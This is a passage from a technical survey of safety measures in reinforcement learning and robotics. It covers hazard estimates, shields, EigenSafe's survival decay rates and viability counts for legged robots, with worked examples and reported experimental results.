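For each action in each state, the agent keeps one estimate of the expected return and another of the hazard. It updates both after every step, in much the same way as Q-learning, and prefers the action with the highest value of

ξ · (expected return) − (hazard),

where the weight ξ is zero or more. The algorithm then searches for the right weight:

1. Start with a weight of 0, so that only hazard counts. The agent learns a policy close to the minimal hazard, which shows whether the limit is achievable.
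2. Raise the weight slightly and continue learning from the existing estimates until the agent's choices settle.
3. Repeat until the hazard passes the limit in one of the states that the user cares about, and go back to a policy that was within it.

For the tank, only the starting state counts. The learned policies varied in quality from one weight to the next, so Geibel and Wysotzki chose the weight with the best return among those within the limit, instead of simply the highest weight within it.

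The limit applies to the finished policy. Nothing restricts how often the agent fails while it is learning, which is acceptable in a simulated tank but not in a real one. Fiorino and colleagues intended their guided mode to prevent these failures during training.

The search can also miss the best solution because it considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. Suppose one such policy has hazard 0, a more profitable one has hazard 0.3 and the limit is 0.15. A controller that tossed a coin at the start of each episode to choose between them would meet the limit exactly and earn more than the safe policy. Geibel and Wysotzki excluded policies like this to make the search more efficient and the agent more predictable.

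### Results in a grid world

The first test of the algorithm used a grid of six by six cells. The eleven cells along the left and bottom edges were failure states. One goal was in the cell next to both edges, and the other was in the top right corner. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.79 and otherwise in one of the other three. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The hazard limit was 0.13 in every cell.

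With a weight of 0, the hazard was below the limit in all 23 cells where the agent has a choice, and the average value was 0.442. The policy with the highest value, computed with a weight of 4, averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two cells. Both cells are next to a failure state, and the nearer goal is three moves away along the dangerous edge. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, with every cell still within the limit.

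Random action is much more dangerous here. Solving the recursion for this grid, with equal chances for the three wrong directions, gives a random-policy hazard that ranges from 0.33, next to the far goal, to 0.84, at the far ends of the row and column beside the failure states. Applying the 0.13 limit to these scores would rule out every cell, even though a good policy can meet the limit from any of them.

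### Results in the tank

In the tank, hazard and return both rose with the weight. At low weights, the controller that could observe the level kept it in range in every test episode. At high weights, the agent came close to always choosing 0.8, which has a hazard of at least 0.43.

Li and colleagues (2002) had already solved the version with only the level. Their method assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows, and it produces a fixed sequence of sixteen outflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that also produces a fixed sequence and another that reacts to the current level. The table gives the total squared deviation from 0.8, where lower is better. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

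| Controller | Hazard limit 0.2 | Hazard limit 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, fixed sequence | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed sequence | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that reacts to the level did best, but it had information that the other two lacked. The learned fixed sequence was slightly better than the other fixed sequence at the looser limit and clearly worse at the stricter one, so most of the improvement seems to come from measuring the level, not from the learning algorithm. Halving the permitted hazard raised the penalty by a factor of 2.6 for the controller that reacts to the level, compared with 6 for the learned fixed sequence.

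In the full task, with limits on the concentrations too, the lowest hazard that the algorithm reached was 0.062, so a plant manager who wanted at most 0.05 would get no policy. The tank's minimal hazard may be lower, since Geibel and Wysotzki expect that a controller with more information, such as inflow rates or past readings, could do better.

They also tried an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch (1999) that handles risk through the variability of the return. It found the policy of always choosing 0.8, but changing its risk setting did not change what it learned. That policy's return is 0 in every run, so it is perfectly safe by any measure of variability.

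After a failure the controller incurs no more penalties, because further violations no longer affect the probability of failing and it could choose 0.8 from then on. This can make failing less costly than staying in range. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) demonstrates the problem in other environments, where controllers under a limit on failure probability broke their constraints to reduce cost. In the simplest environment, failing runs cost 0.96 on average and safe runs 16.38. When the objective counted only the performance of safe runs, failing runs cost 6.85 and safe runs 16.23. Geibel and Wysotzki don't report costs separately for failing runs, so it is unclear whether their controller also broke its constraint to reduce cost.

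### What a large penalty hides

Geibel and Wysotzki object that a large penalty leaves the probability of failure unknown. For example, if the penalty for failing is 100 and a policy's expected return is −2, the policy may fail in 2% of episodes and incur no other penalties, or it may never fail and incur other penalties averaging 2 per episode. A user who will accept a hazard of 5% also can't know in advance which penalty will produce it.

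They show that if return and hazard have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ leads to the same optimal policies as a penalty of 1/ξ for failure. A weight of 0.64 is equivalent to a penalty of about 1.6, and a weight of 4 to a penalty of 0.25. A designer could therefore do the same search by trying a range of penalties and measuring the hazard under each. The advantage of their method is the separate hazard estimate, which the designer can use to decide when to stop.

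Another option is to limit the expected number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 1 − δ/(T+1) to a total for each unsafe step and subtracts δ/(T+1) for each safe one, over T+1 steps. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero means keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than that number, so it is also at most δ. The reverse doesn't hold. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes but then stays unsafe for ten steps averages 0.1 unsafe steps, so it exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the expected number even though it meets the same limit on the probability. In the tank the two limits are equivalent, because an episode ends at its first failure and the number of unsafe steps is always 0 or 1.

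That is also why Geibel and Wysotzki could use fairly ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) deals with limits on the probability that an accumulated cost passes a threshold. Whether a policy meets such a limit depends on the whole distribution of the cost near the threshold, and a small error in the model can change the result.

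### Safe policies and safe states

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions. They consider robots that may get stuck or break while exploring unfamiliar surroundings. They call a policy safe at level δ if a robot following it can get home with probability at least δ when recalled at a random moment.

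The counterexample has a start state S, a state B and a state E that the robot cannot leave. A policy that takes the actions a, a, b, a, b and keeps alternating is safe at a level of 0.8. A policy that takes a once and then c every time is certain to end in E. Both policies take action a in S and pass through B, so a designer who marks that action as safe allows the second policy, and one who marks it as unsafe rules out the first.

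Moldovan and Abbeel add that safety depends on which states a robot visits and how often. An action that fails one time in a hundred is a small risk if the robot takes it once, but taking it a hundred times gives a 63% chance of failure.

So keeping an agent to states and actions with low scores does not guarantee a low total probability of failure. The Hazard Indicator's threshold gives a guarantee only where it prevents failure altogether, as in the grid without noise. Hazard under a stated policy, whether random or learned, remains a valid measure because the policy is part of its definition. The minimal hazard also remains valid as a measure of what the best policy could still achieve.

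Moldovan and Abbeel's own algorithm first gives each state a score, which is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from that state under the best return policy. It then looks for an exploration policy that keeps the average score, with a correction for uncertainty about the terrain, at or above δ. The framework can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined set of safe states. So they object to treating a list of states as the whole definition of safety, but a designer can still use such a list to define failure.

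Another of their counterexamples shows that averaging over an uncertain model can understate a hazard. Suppose a gate on the robot's only way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

They tested this in a simulation of a rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. With no safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater, and a constraint based on averaged probabilities worked just as badly. With their own constraint set to 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did with no constraint, measured by the reduction in the map's entropy.

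### Why state-by-state limits don't bound the total

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, return to enforcing a limit on failure while an agent acts. A shield takes the history of the episode and the agent's proposed action, and either allows the action or replaces it with one that doesn't raise the minimal hazard. If the limit is zero, the shield needs only the current state, and it blocks every action that leaves any unavoidable chance of failure. It then prevents every failure and never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

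This stops working once the user allows some failure. In one of the paper's examples, the agent passes three points in a row. At each of the first two, the agent can either take a gamble that fails with probability 0.1 or avoid it at no risk. At the third, it has to take the gamble, so the minimal hazard is 0.1. Taking one optional gamble raises the probability of failure to 0.19, and taking both raises it to 0.271.

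Suppose the limit is 0.2. An established type of shield blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable hazard by too much. Each optional gamble raises that hazard from 0.1 to 0.19, so a shield that permits one also permits the other, and the agent can exceed the limit by taking both. With twenty optional gambles instead of two, the total probability of failure could reach 0.89.

Heck and colleagues keep track of the total with a quantity they call incurred risk. At each step, it adds

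P(history so far) · (lowest hazard after the choice − lowest hazard before it).

In the example, the unavoidable part is 0.1. The first optional gamble adds 0.09. The agent survives to the second with probability 0.9, so the second adds 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, and the three parts sum to 0.271. If every episode ends, any policy's hazard is the minimal hazard at the start plus the increases due to its choices over all possible histories. The agent's choices account for all of cell 1's 0.8 in the fair corridor, and for none of the hazard in the machine that breaks down whichever button the operator presses.

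A shield, however, can observe only the history that actually happens. Suppose the agent goes to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has one harmless action and one that always fails. If the limit is 0.5, a policy meets it by failing in only one room, but not by failing in both. When the agent proposes the failing action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both enforce the limit on every policy and leave every safe policy unchanged.

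*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appears to contradict this. Its shield works with ranges of transition probabilities instead of exact ones, and the paper claims the shield admits exactly the safe policies. The two results are probably compatible because they use different kinds of shield. An earlier design, in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds safety information to the state. If the agent had to declare, before entering a room, how much of the permitted hazard it was reserving for each one, the shield would have the information it needs. A score for each state can then enforce the total, provided the state includes how much of the permitted hazard is left.

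Heck and colleagues also measured the hazard of three agents without a shield in four simulated tasks. One, the greedy agent, had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. Another, the cautious agent, had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices. The minimal hazard is 0 in all four tasks.

| Task | Greedy | Cautious | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.733 |
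| Serving requests on a battery | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.131 |
| Drone delivery, smaller map | 0.240 | 0.014 | 0.962 |
| Drone delivery, larger map | 0.912 | 0.016 | 1 |

Random action is the most dangerous in three of the tasks, but in the battery task it is much safer than the greedy agent. The hazard measured under a random policy is therefore not an upper limit on the hazard of a trained agent, even one that isn't trying to fail.

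The battery task also shows the weakness of state-by-state limits in practice. A shield that compared hazards before and after each action allowed every choice the greedy agent made, and the agent's hazard stayed at 0.479 whether the total limit was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2. Heck and colleagues built another shield from a million recorded steps, checking the total each time they permitted another choice. This shield reduced the hazard to 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097 respectively, while still allowing between 79% and 91% of the agent's choices.

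## How fast survival decays in a robot that must eventually fail

Heck and colleagues' shields keep the total probability of failure below a limit. Such a limit makes sense only if the task ends or the agent can reach somewhere safe to stay, and for many robots neither is true. If a robot works indefinitely and noise can always push it off course, it will eventually fail, so its hazard over an unlimited horizon is 1 wherever it starts. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) instead propose measuring how fast the robot's survival probability shrinks with each step.

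### Why the hazard reaches 1

Suppose a robot has at least a 1% chance of failing within the next 100 steps, whatever safe state it is in. It survives 100 steps with probability at most 0.99, 200 steps with probability at most 0.99², and 100,000 steps with probability at most about 0.00004. A smaller minimum chance of failure would delay failure but not prevent it, as long as that minimum is above zero and applies in every safe state.

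A robot can avoid failure forever only if the safe states contain a set that it never leaves once inside, which verification researchers call an absorbing set. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that such a set must exist if a policy has any chance of avoiding failure forever, even from one state. A survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), gives the corresponding theorem for continuous systems. If a closed and bounded safe region contains no absorbing set, the probability of surviving forever is zero from every state in it.

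A better policy doesn't necessarily help. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) shows that even the best policy can keep the hazard below 1 only if it can stay in some part of the safe region with certainty. Always stepping right did this in the walled corridor, so only the random-policy hazard was 1 everywhere. If a robot has unbounded noise, its minimal hazard can be 1 everywhere too. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) models two-legged walkers on ground whose slope changes at each step according to a normal distribution. The probability of falling tends to 1 over time for any amount of roughness, presumably because a normal distribution occasionally produces a slope too steep for any walker.

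Hazard over an unlimited horizon is also very sensitive to small errors. A machine that never fails has a hazard of 0, while one that fails once in a million steps has a hazard of 1, even though their survival probabilities per step, 1 and 0.999999, are almost the same. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) makes the general point that a bound on the error in one step doesn't carry over to an unlimited horizon.

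### Three cells in a row

An agent moves along a row of three safe cells with a failure cell at each end. At each step, it goes left, stays put or goes right with equal probability. The corridor's recursion gives the agent's survival probabilities if failure cells have the value 0 and every safe cell starts at 1.

| Steps | Survival from the middle | Survival from an edge | Hazard from the middle | Hazard from an edge | Ratio of survival |
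| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.863 | 0.903 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.000023 | 0.000016 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 | 1.41 |

After 50 steps, the hazards for starting in the middle and starting at an edge are the same to five decimal places. But an agent that started in the middle is still 1.41 times as likely to have survived as one that started at an edge. From the third step on, each step multiplies both survival probabilities by about 0.805.

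The rate becomes constant because the surviving agents settle into a fixed distribution across the cells. After a few steps, about 41% of them are in the middle cell and 29% are in each edge cell. On the next step, a third of those at the edges fail, or 19.5% of all survivors, and the rest are distributed as before. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) describes such distributions, which stay the same among the survivors and make the time to failure exactly exponential.

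The recursion gives the same rate. Each round of averaging turns a list of three values, one for each cell, into a new list. For most lists, the proportions between the values change, but the list 1, 1.41, 1 becomes 0.805, 1.138, 0.805, which is the old list multiplied by 0.805. A list that the recursion only multiplies by a constant is called an eigenfunction, and that constant is its eigenvalue.

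Two other lists also keep their shape here: 1, 0, −1 has a factor of 1/3, and 1, −1.41, 1 has a factor of −0.14. At the start, every cell has a survival probability of 1. The list 1, 1, 1 is a mixture of the first and last of these eigenfunctions, and the last almost vanishes within a few steps. What remains is the dominant eigenfunction, the one with the largest factor. Survival over a long period is therefore approximately

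P(survive t steps from x) ≈ c · φ(x) · γᵗ,

where γ is the dominant eigenvalue, φ is the dominant eigenfunction, and c is the same for every state. Only the ratios between values of φ matter, so Jang and colleagues set the largest to 1. The edges then score 0.71 and the middle scores 1.

The eigenvalue measures the safety of the policy as a whole, and the eigenfunction gives the relative safety of each state under that policy. Both change with the policy. Suppose the agent moves to the middle cell, or stays there if it is already in it, with probability 0.8 and makes each of the other two moves with probability 0.1. The eigenvalue rises to 0.98, and the middle is then only 1.10 times as safe as the edges.

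Researchers studying walking robots had already used this eigenvalue. *First Passage Value* (2014) describes how to use it to predict the number of steps a robot takes before falling, and *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies the idea to learned walking policies. Once the chance of surviving each step has settled at γ, the average time to failure is 1/(1 − γ), or about 5 steps for random moves in the three cells and 54 steps for the more careful policy. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) computes an average for each starting state. For random moves in the three cells, that average is 6 steps from the middle and 4.5 from an edge.

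These calculations need a table of transition probabilities between states. EigenSafe's main advance is a way to learn both the eigenvalue and the eigenfunction from experience, without a model.

### Scoring a map and its actions

Jang and colleagues illustrate the two quantities on a small map with twelve safe cells. Each cell has an arrow, and the agent moves in that direction with probability 0.6. It has a probability of 0.1 of moving in each of the other three directions, and 0.1 of staying where it is. The agent fails if it enters a grey cell or leaves the map.

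The eigenfunction ranges from 0.286 to 1.000, so in the long run an agent is 3.5 times as likely to survive from the safest cell as from the most dangerous one. The paper plots survival over 20 steps from three of the cells on a logarithmic scale. The curves start differently but become parallel, as expected if the cells share one decay rate.

An action can also be given a score, proportional to the average eigenfunction value of the states it leads to. From the leftmost cell of the three-cell row, stepping left scores 0, staying scores 0.71 and stepping right scores 1. Like Geibel and Wysotzki's hazard of an action, the score is for taking the action once and then returning to the usual policy.

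### Learning the decay rate from experience

In a small system, power iteration finds the dominant pair. It applies the recursion to a list of numbers, divides the result by its largest value and repeats. In the three-cell row, starting from 1, 1, 1, the largest values before each division are 1, 0.778, 0.810 and 0.804. The fourth is within about 0.001 of 0.805.

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for a list, so Jang and colleagues train a neural network ψ to score states and actions and learn γ as a single extra number. The training data are records of a state, an action and the next state. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

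1. (ψ(next state, next action) − γ · ψ(state, action))², averaged over the data, with ψ equal to 0 after a failure.
2. (largest ψ in the data − 1)², which stops the network from satisfying the first term by scoring everything 0.

The other eigenfunctions also satisfy the first term, but under the paper's assumptions, every real eigenfunction except the dominant one has both positive and negative values, like 1, 0, −1 in the example. Jang and colleagues therefore add an optional penalty for negative scores. To support training a neural network this way, they point to its similarity to power iteration and report that it converged in their experiments, but they don't prove that it always finds the dominant pair.

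To train a safer policy, the method requires γ to be at least some target. An agent can't easily adjust single actions to satisfy a condition on the whole system, so the method uses an equivalent condition on each step: the expected score after the step must be at least the target times the score before it. The algorithm maximises reward with a penalty for breaking this condition, and adjusts the size of the penalty as it learns.

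The target eigenvalue has to be very close to 1. Ignoring differences between starting states, an eigenvalue of 0.99 means that only about 2% of episodes last 400 steps without a failure, while at 0.999 about 67% do. Jang and colleagues set the target to exactly 1. A robot that must eventually fail can't reach that, so the condition constantly pushes it towards safer behaviour. Unlike Geibel and Wysotzki's limit, a target of 1 doesn't let the user choose an acceptable level of risk, although a lower target could.

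The first version of EigenSafe instead learned a backup policy that chose the highest-scoring action, and a filter switched to this policy when a proposed action scored too low. Jang and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, such as stopping a running robot from flipping over. The 2026 version criticises switching filters for having no principled way to balance safety against performance.

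### Four simulated tasks

The 2026 experiments use four modified versions of standard simulated tasks.

| Task | Goal | Failure | Longest episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheetahLow | Run forwards on two legs | Torso rises above a set height | 200 steps |
| HopperHigh | Hop forwards on one leg | Torso drops below a height of 0.85 | 400 steps |
| LunarLanderHard | Land a spacecraft | Speed above 0.5, tilt above 45 degrees or too far to one side | 400 steps |
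| AntBall | Walk forwards on four legs | A ball falls off a plate on the robot's back | 400 steps |

Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe with three other algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises reward without regard to safety. RESPO learns to predict future violations and penalises them. EFPPO gives the policy a safety budget and searches for the right one. They trained each algorithm four times per task and tested each run on five episodes in each of the last three evaluation rounds, for a total of 60 episodes per algorithm on each task.

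Jang and colleagues plot total reward against the number of steps before the first failure, but give no table of failure rates. They say EigenSafe had the best combination of reward and steps before failure in all four tasks. Its estimated eigenvalue rose towards 1 during training. Their descriptions of the result vary in strength. In the introduction they call EigenSafe "comparable" to modern baselines in performance and safety, in the results section they claim a better balance, and on the project page they claim higher reward with better constraint satisfaction in every task.

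The middle claim seems the most reasonable for these tasks, though the comparison with EFPPO is less direct. EFPPO minimises a cost, so Jang and colleagues had to convert their rewards to fit it.

They attribute the improvement to a more accurate assessment of safety. This is plausible, particularly because RESPO uses the unlimited-horizon probability, which can be the same in every state. But the experiments compare whole algorithms, which differ in other ways too. A direct test would compare each algorithm's predicted survival probabilities with the survival rates its policy achieves.

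### A robot arm pouring almonds

The last experiment uses a real UR3 robot arm, which has to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan on a toy stove. Spilling almonds outside the pan or colliding with anything is a failure. A pretrained network turns images from the arm's two cameras into numbers. Together with the position of the arm and gripper, these make a state of 776 numbers.

People operated the arm by remote control to produce 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. The failed ones included at least 50 examples of each of four failures: touching the ground with the gripper, spilling while lifting, dropping almonds on the way and missing the pan. Jang and colleagues trained one network to imitate the demonstrations and another to score actions for safety. At each step, the first network proposed 50 actions and the arm carried out the one with the k-th highest safety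 score.

Jang and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of five values of k. Choosing the tenth-best action worked best, and it was safer than both an unfiltered imitation policy and one trained only on the successful demonstrations. Lower-ranked actions generally led to more failures, but the top-ranked action did worse than the tenth-best, which they explain by the network's tendency to misjudge actions unlike those in its data. In one unfiltered run, the score fell when the gripper held the bowl unsteadily, before any almonds spilled.

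The ranking of the methods is encouraging, but 20 trials are too few to establish a low hazard. Even if all 20 were safe, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The results are published in a chart, without exact percentages in the text.

The scores also don't measure the hazard of the filtered arm. They measure survival if the arm continues like the demonstrations, of which 58% failed, whereas the filtered arm keeps choosing safer actions. Such scores can still rank actions usefully, as they did here. The method needs examples of failure to learn from, and these are much easier to collect in a task with almonds than in medicine or aviation.

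### When one rate is not enough

The formula for long-run survival requires the safe region to be bounded and the probabilities of moving between states to vary smoothly. Starting from any safe state, the agent must also be able to get close to any other before failing, and there must be a single number of steps after which it could be anywhere in the safe region. Jang and colleagues consider these conditions mild for real robots, because noise connects the safe states and prevents rigid cycles.

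Suppose, though, that the three-cell row is one room, and that in a second, unconnected room the agent survives each step with probability 0.9. The dominant eigenvalue is then 0.9, and the eigenfunction is 0 in all three cells of the first room. Those zeros are right in the very long run, when the probability of survival in the first room is negligible compared with the second, but the scores no longer show that the middle cell is safer than the edges. If the two rooms had the same decay rate, the eigenfunction wouldn't be unique, and the comparison between the rooms would be arbitrary.

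Cycles cause a different problem because they can leave no eigenvalue dominant. In an appendix, Jang and colleagues describe an agent that alternates between two states, with a 50% chance of failing at each step. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, which have equal magnitude. Survival still halves at every step because the states are identical. But if the agent survives the move out of the first state with probability 0.9 and the move out of the second with probability 0.4, the ratio of the two states' survival probabilities alternates forever between 2.25 and 1. The eigenfunction gives a ratio of 1.5, which matches neither value.

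Even when one rate eventually dominates, it may take a long time to do so. *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) shows that the time a system takes to settle depends on the gap between its two slowest rates of decay. For example, a dangerous room might have a 10% chance of failure per step and a safer one a 1% chance, with a door between them that the agent passes through once in a thousand steps. The safer room is 90 times as safe as measured by the eigenfunction, but an agent that starts there is only about 2.6 times as likely to survive 10 steps. The ratio gets close to 90 only after about 100 steps.

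The pouring task violates the condition on connected states, since almonds in the pan don't return to the bowl. The scores seem to have been useful anyway, perhaps because the task has a safe end.

### A safe place to stop, discounting and a fixed horizon

If a robot can stop somewhere safe, the ordinary hazard is useful again. With a safe exit instead of a failure cell at the right-hand end of the row, the hazards over an unlimited horizon are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The dominant eigenvalue is now 1, and the eigenfunction is the survival probability, which is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in those cells and 1 at the exit. EigenSafe's score therefore equals one minus the hazard. Safe places to stop are hard to find in a complicated system, and the 2021 survey lists computing absorbing sets in continuous systems as an open problem.

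Discounting has the same effect as adding an imaginary chance of stopping safely before each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that chance is 10%, and the hazard in the original row is 0.68 at the edges and 0.58 in the middle. With a factor of 0.99, the hazards rise to 0.957 and 0.942, and they approach 1 as the factor does. Jang and colleagues object that artificial discount factors can undermine safety guarantees, which is a fair objection when the robot has no such chance of stopping safely.

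The simplest remedy is to count failures over a fixed number of steps, like the three-step limit in the grid world. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines safety this way. This gives an actual probability and doesn't depend on having one dominant rate. But many states score 0 if the horizon is too short, and they all score nearly 1 if it is too long.

A decay rate doesn't require a choice of horizon, but it doesn't reflect early failures. Suppose one policy fails half the time at the start and then survives each step with probability 0.999, while another has no early danger and survives each step with probability 0.998. The first has the higher eigenvalue, but its chance of surviving 400 steps is 34%, compared with 45% for the second. The first is safer only for tasks longer than about 700 steps. Hazard over the length of the task is the better measure when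 that length is known, and the decay rate is more useful for a robot with no planned end to its work.

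## Legged robots and the number of actions that keep them upright

EigenSafe's decay rate depends on the policy, so an engineer can't calculate it from a robot's design alone. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) score each state by how many of the available actions leave survival possible. This score depends only on the robot.

The definitions assume deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A state is viable if at least one policy can avoid failure forever from it. The viable set contains every state-action pair that leads to a viable state, and the safety measure Λ(s) is the number of actions in state s that do so. If the actions form a continuous range, such as the angles at which a leg can land, Λ(s) is the size of the part of that range that leads to viable states.

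Dividing Λ(s) by the number of available actions gives the probability that an agent survives if it picks one action at random and then always follows the safest policy. The agent survives only if the random action leads to a viable state. For example, if one of four actions is fatal in one state and three of four are fatal in another, the minimal hazard is 0 in both, but the probability of survival is 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

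"Fatal" here includes actions that make failure inevitable later. In the paper's example, a spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity is stronger closer to the ground. The ship can use either of two levels of thrust or fall. In state 3 only one of these actions is viable, and in state 4 the ship has not crashed yet but no action can save it. Fiorino and colleagues' one-step score misses this kind of danger. It was 0 for the patient in the waiting room, where the share of viable actions is only 0.5.

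*VOCALoco* (Wu et al., 2025) uses the word "viability" differently, to mean the likelihood that a trained walking skill moves a robot forward over a fixed horizon without a collision. This is a survival probability under a learned policy.

### Two legs compared before there is a controller

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, used the viable set to study which robot designs make a controller easier to learn. They compared two simple models of a runner, each an 80 kg mass bouncing on one weightless leg. One leg is a straight spring, and the other has a knee with a spring in the joint, so its stiffness changes as it bends.

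The controller chooses the leg's landing angle once per stride, at the highest point of the flight. Total energy is constant, so the share of it that is in height rather than forward speed fully describes the state. The runner fails if its body hits the ground or it reverses direction.

Heim and Spröwitz simulated one stride for each state-angle pair on a grid of 800 states by 800 angles. They started with all the pairs that avoided immediate failure, removed those that led to a state with no pairs left, and repeated this until nothing changed.

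The two legs have the same viable states, so their minimal hazard is the same. But the viable set is 36% larger for the leg with a knee, which makes a randomly chosen landing angle 36% more likely to be viable, averaged over the states.

They then let the landing angle miss its target by up to a fixed amount at every stride, and calculated whether any controller could still avoid failure forever. A controller can do this for errors of up to 10.75 degrees with the straight spring and up to 20 degrees with the knee. These are worst-case limits, so they hold however the errors are distributed within the range.

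More viable actions don't always mean a larger tolerance for error, because tolerance also depends on how those actions are arranged. A single band of viable angles 20 degrees wide tolerates errors of up to 10 degrees either way, while two separate 10-degree bands with the same total width tolerate errors of only 5 degrees.

Earlier studies of these models held the landing angle fixed and looked for the states from which the runner settles into a steady gait without control. By that test, a knee seemed useful only at lower speeds. Heim and Spröwitz found that the set of states from which a controller can tolerate errors also shrinks at higher speeds, but less drastically.

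They also used the count to improve a design. For a simulated one-legged robot with motors at the hip and knee, an algorithm searched for the leg stiffness that maximized the viable share of all combinations of state and action. This share equals the chance that a random action is viable in a randomly chosen state. It rose from 0.08 to 0.23, while the set of viable states hardly changed.

That average weights every state equally, however often the robot visits it, if at all. *Softness is something you also need! Why compliance helps control* (2026), which studies walkers with flexible ankles, argues that a comparison of designs should consider both how many viable states there are and how probable each one is.

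The main obstacle is the size of the grid. The robot has eight state variables and two motor torques, which Heim and Spröwitz reduced to height, speed, landing angle and thrust. Their grid had 160,000 points, equivalent to 20 values per variable, and the search took about 3.5 hours on a 28-core computer. A grid with the same resolution for all ten original variables would need about ten trillion points.

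A coarse grid may also misclassify states. Heim and Spröwitz say that lower resolution makes their sets more conservative without mislabelling points, but *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that standard grid methods can classify unsafe states as safe, and that the guarantees of these methods hold only as the grid becomes infinitely fine. The comparison between the two legs is probably reliable at 800 points per side, but a count near the edge of the viable set would need a separate check.

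### Learning the count by falling over

Heim and colleagues wanted a robot to learn the measure without a model. Their algorithm keeps an estimate, for each state and action, of the number of viable actions in the state that follows. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers values between known points and says how uncertain they are, supplies the estimates. At each step the algorithm does the following:

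1. It selects the actions that are likely enough to lead to a state with a sufficient safety measure.
2. Among these it tries the one whose estimate is most uncertain. If there are none, it tries the one that seems safest.
3. If the robot fails, it records a 0 for that action. Otherwise it records its current estimate for the new state.

A robot that enters a doomed state gets no immediate signal, because it has not failed yet. The zeros have to spread backwards from failure, first to states where every action fails immediately and then to states that lead only to those. Heim and colleagues prove that with unlimited random sampling, every doomed action eventually gets a 0. The practical algorithm gives up this guarantee to fail less often.

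They tested it on a version of the spaceship with continuous height and thrust, and on the runner with the straight spring. The spaceship started with a deliberately bad estimate of the viable set, but after 250 trials the estimate was close to the true set. The spaceship crashed in about 20 of those trials (8%), and the runner fell in about 40 of 500 (also 8%). The paper doesn't report how often a robot choosing actions at random would have failed, so it is hard to tell how much the algorithm helped.

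A graded score had a clear advantage over a yes-or-no label. The number of viable actions shrinks gradually towards most edges of the viable set, so the algorithm could infer where those edges were with few or no failures. It needed many more failures at one edge of the runner's set, where the number drops suddenly.

Both systems have only one state variable and one action. Heim and colleagues used the known true answer to choose settings for the Gaussian process. They recommend the method for robots whose failures are "costly but not critical", such as small legged robots, and say that scaling it to more dimensions is a key challenge.

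### From single actions to sequences

The safety measure accounts for only the next random action. In the walled corridor, both actions are viable in cells 2 to 5, so these cells get the same score even though cell 2 is much closer to failure. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, account for later actions too by using a common training technique called entropy regularization.

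The entropy of a choice measures how unpredictable it is. If an agent takes action a with probability π(a), the entropy is −Σ π(a) ln π(a). It is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and ln n when it is equally likely to take any of n actions. Entropy regularization adds the entropy, multiplied by a weight called the temperature, to the reward at each step. Its usual purpose is to make the agent explore.

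Requiring that a policy never fail limits this bonus, because the policy can then choose only among viable actions and its entropy in a state s is at most ln Λ(s). Massiani and colleagues argue that the agent will therefore avoid states with few viable actions and states that lead to them. They leave a formal account to future work, but for deterministic systems a counting argument gives an exact link with random-policy hazard.

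Suppose every state has n actions. There are nᵀ sequences of T actions, and an agent that acts at random is equally likely to carry out any of them. If N(s) of them avoid failure from state s, then

P(survive T random actions from s) = N(s) / nᵀ.

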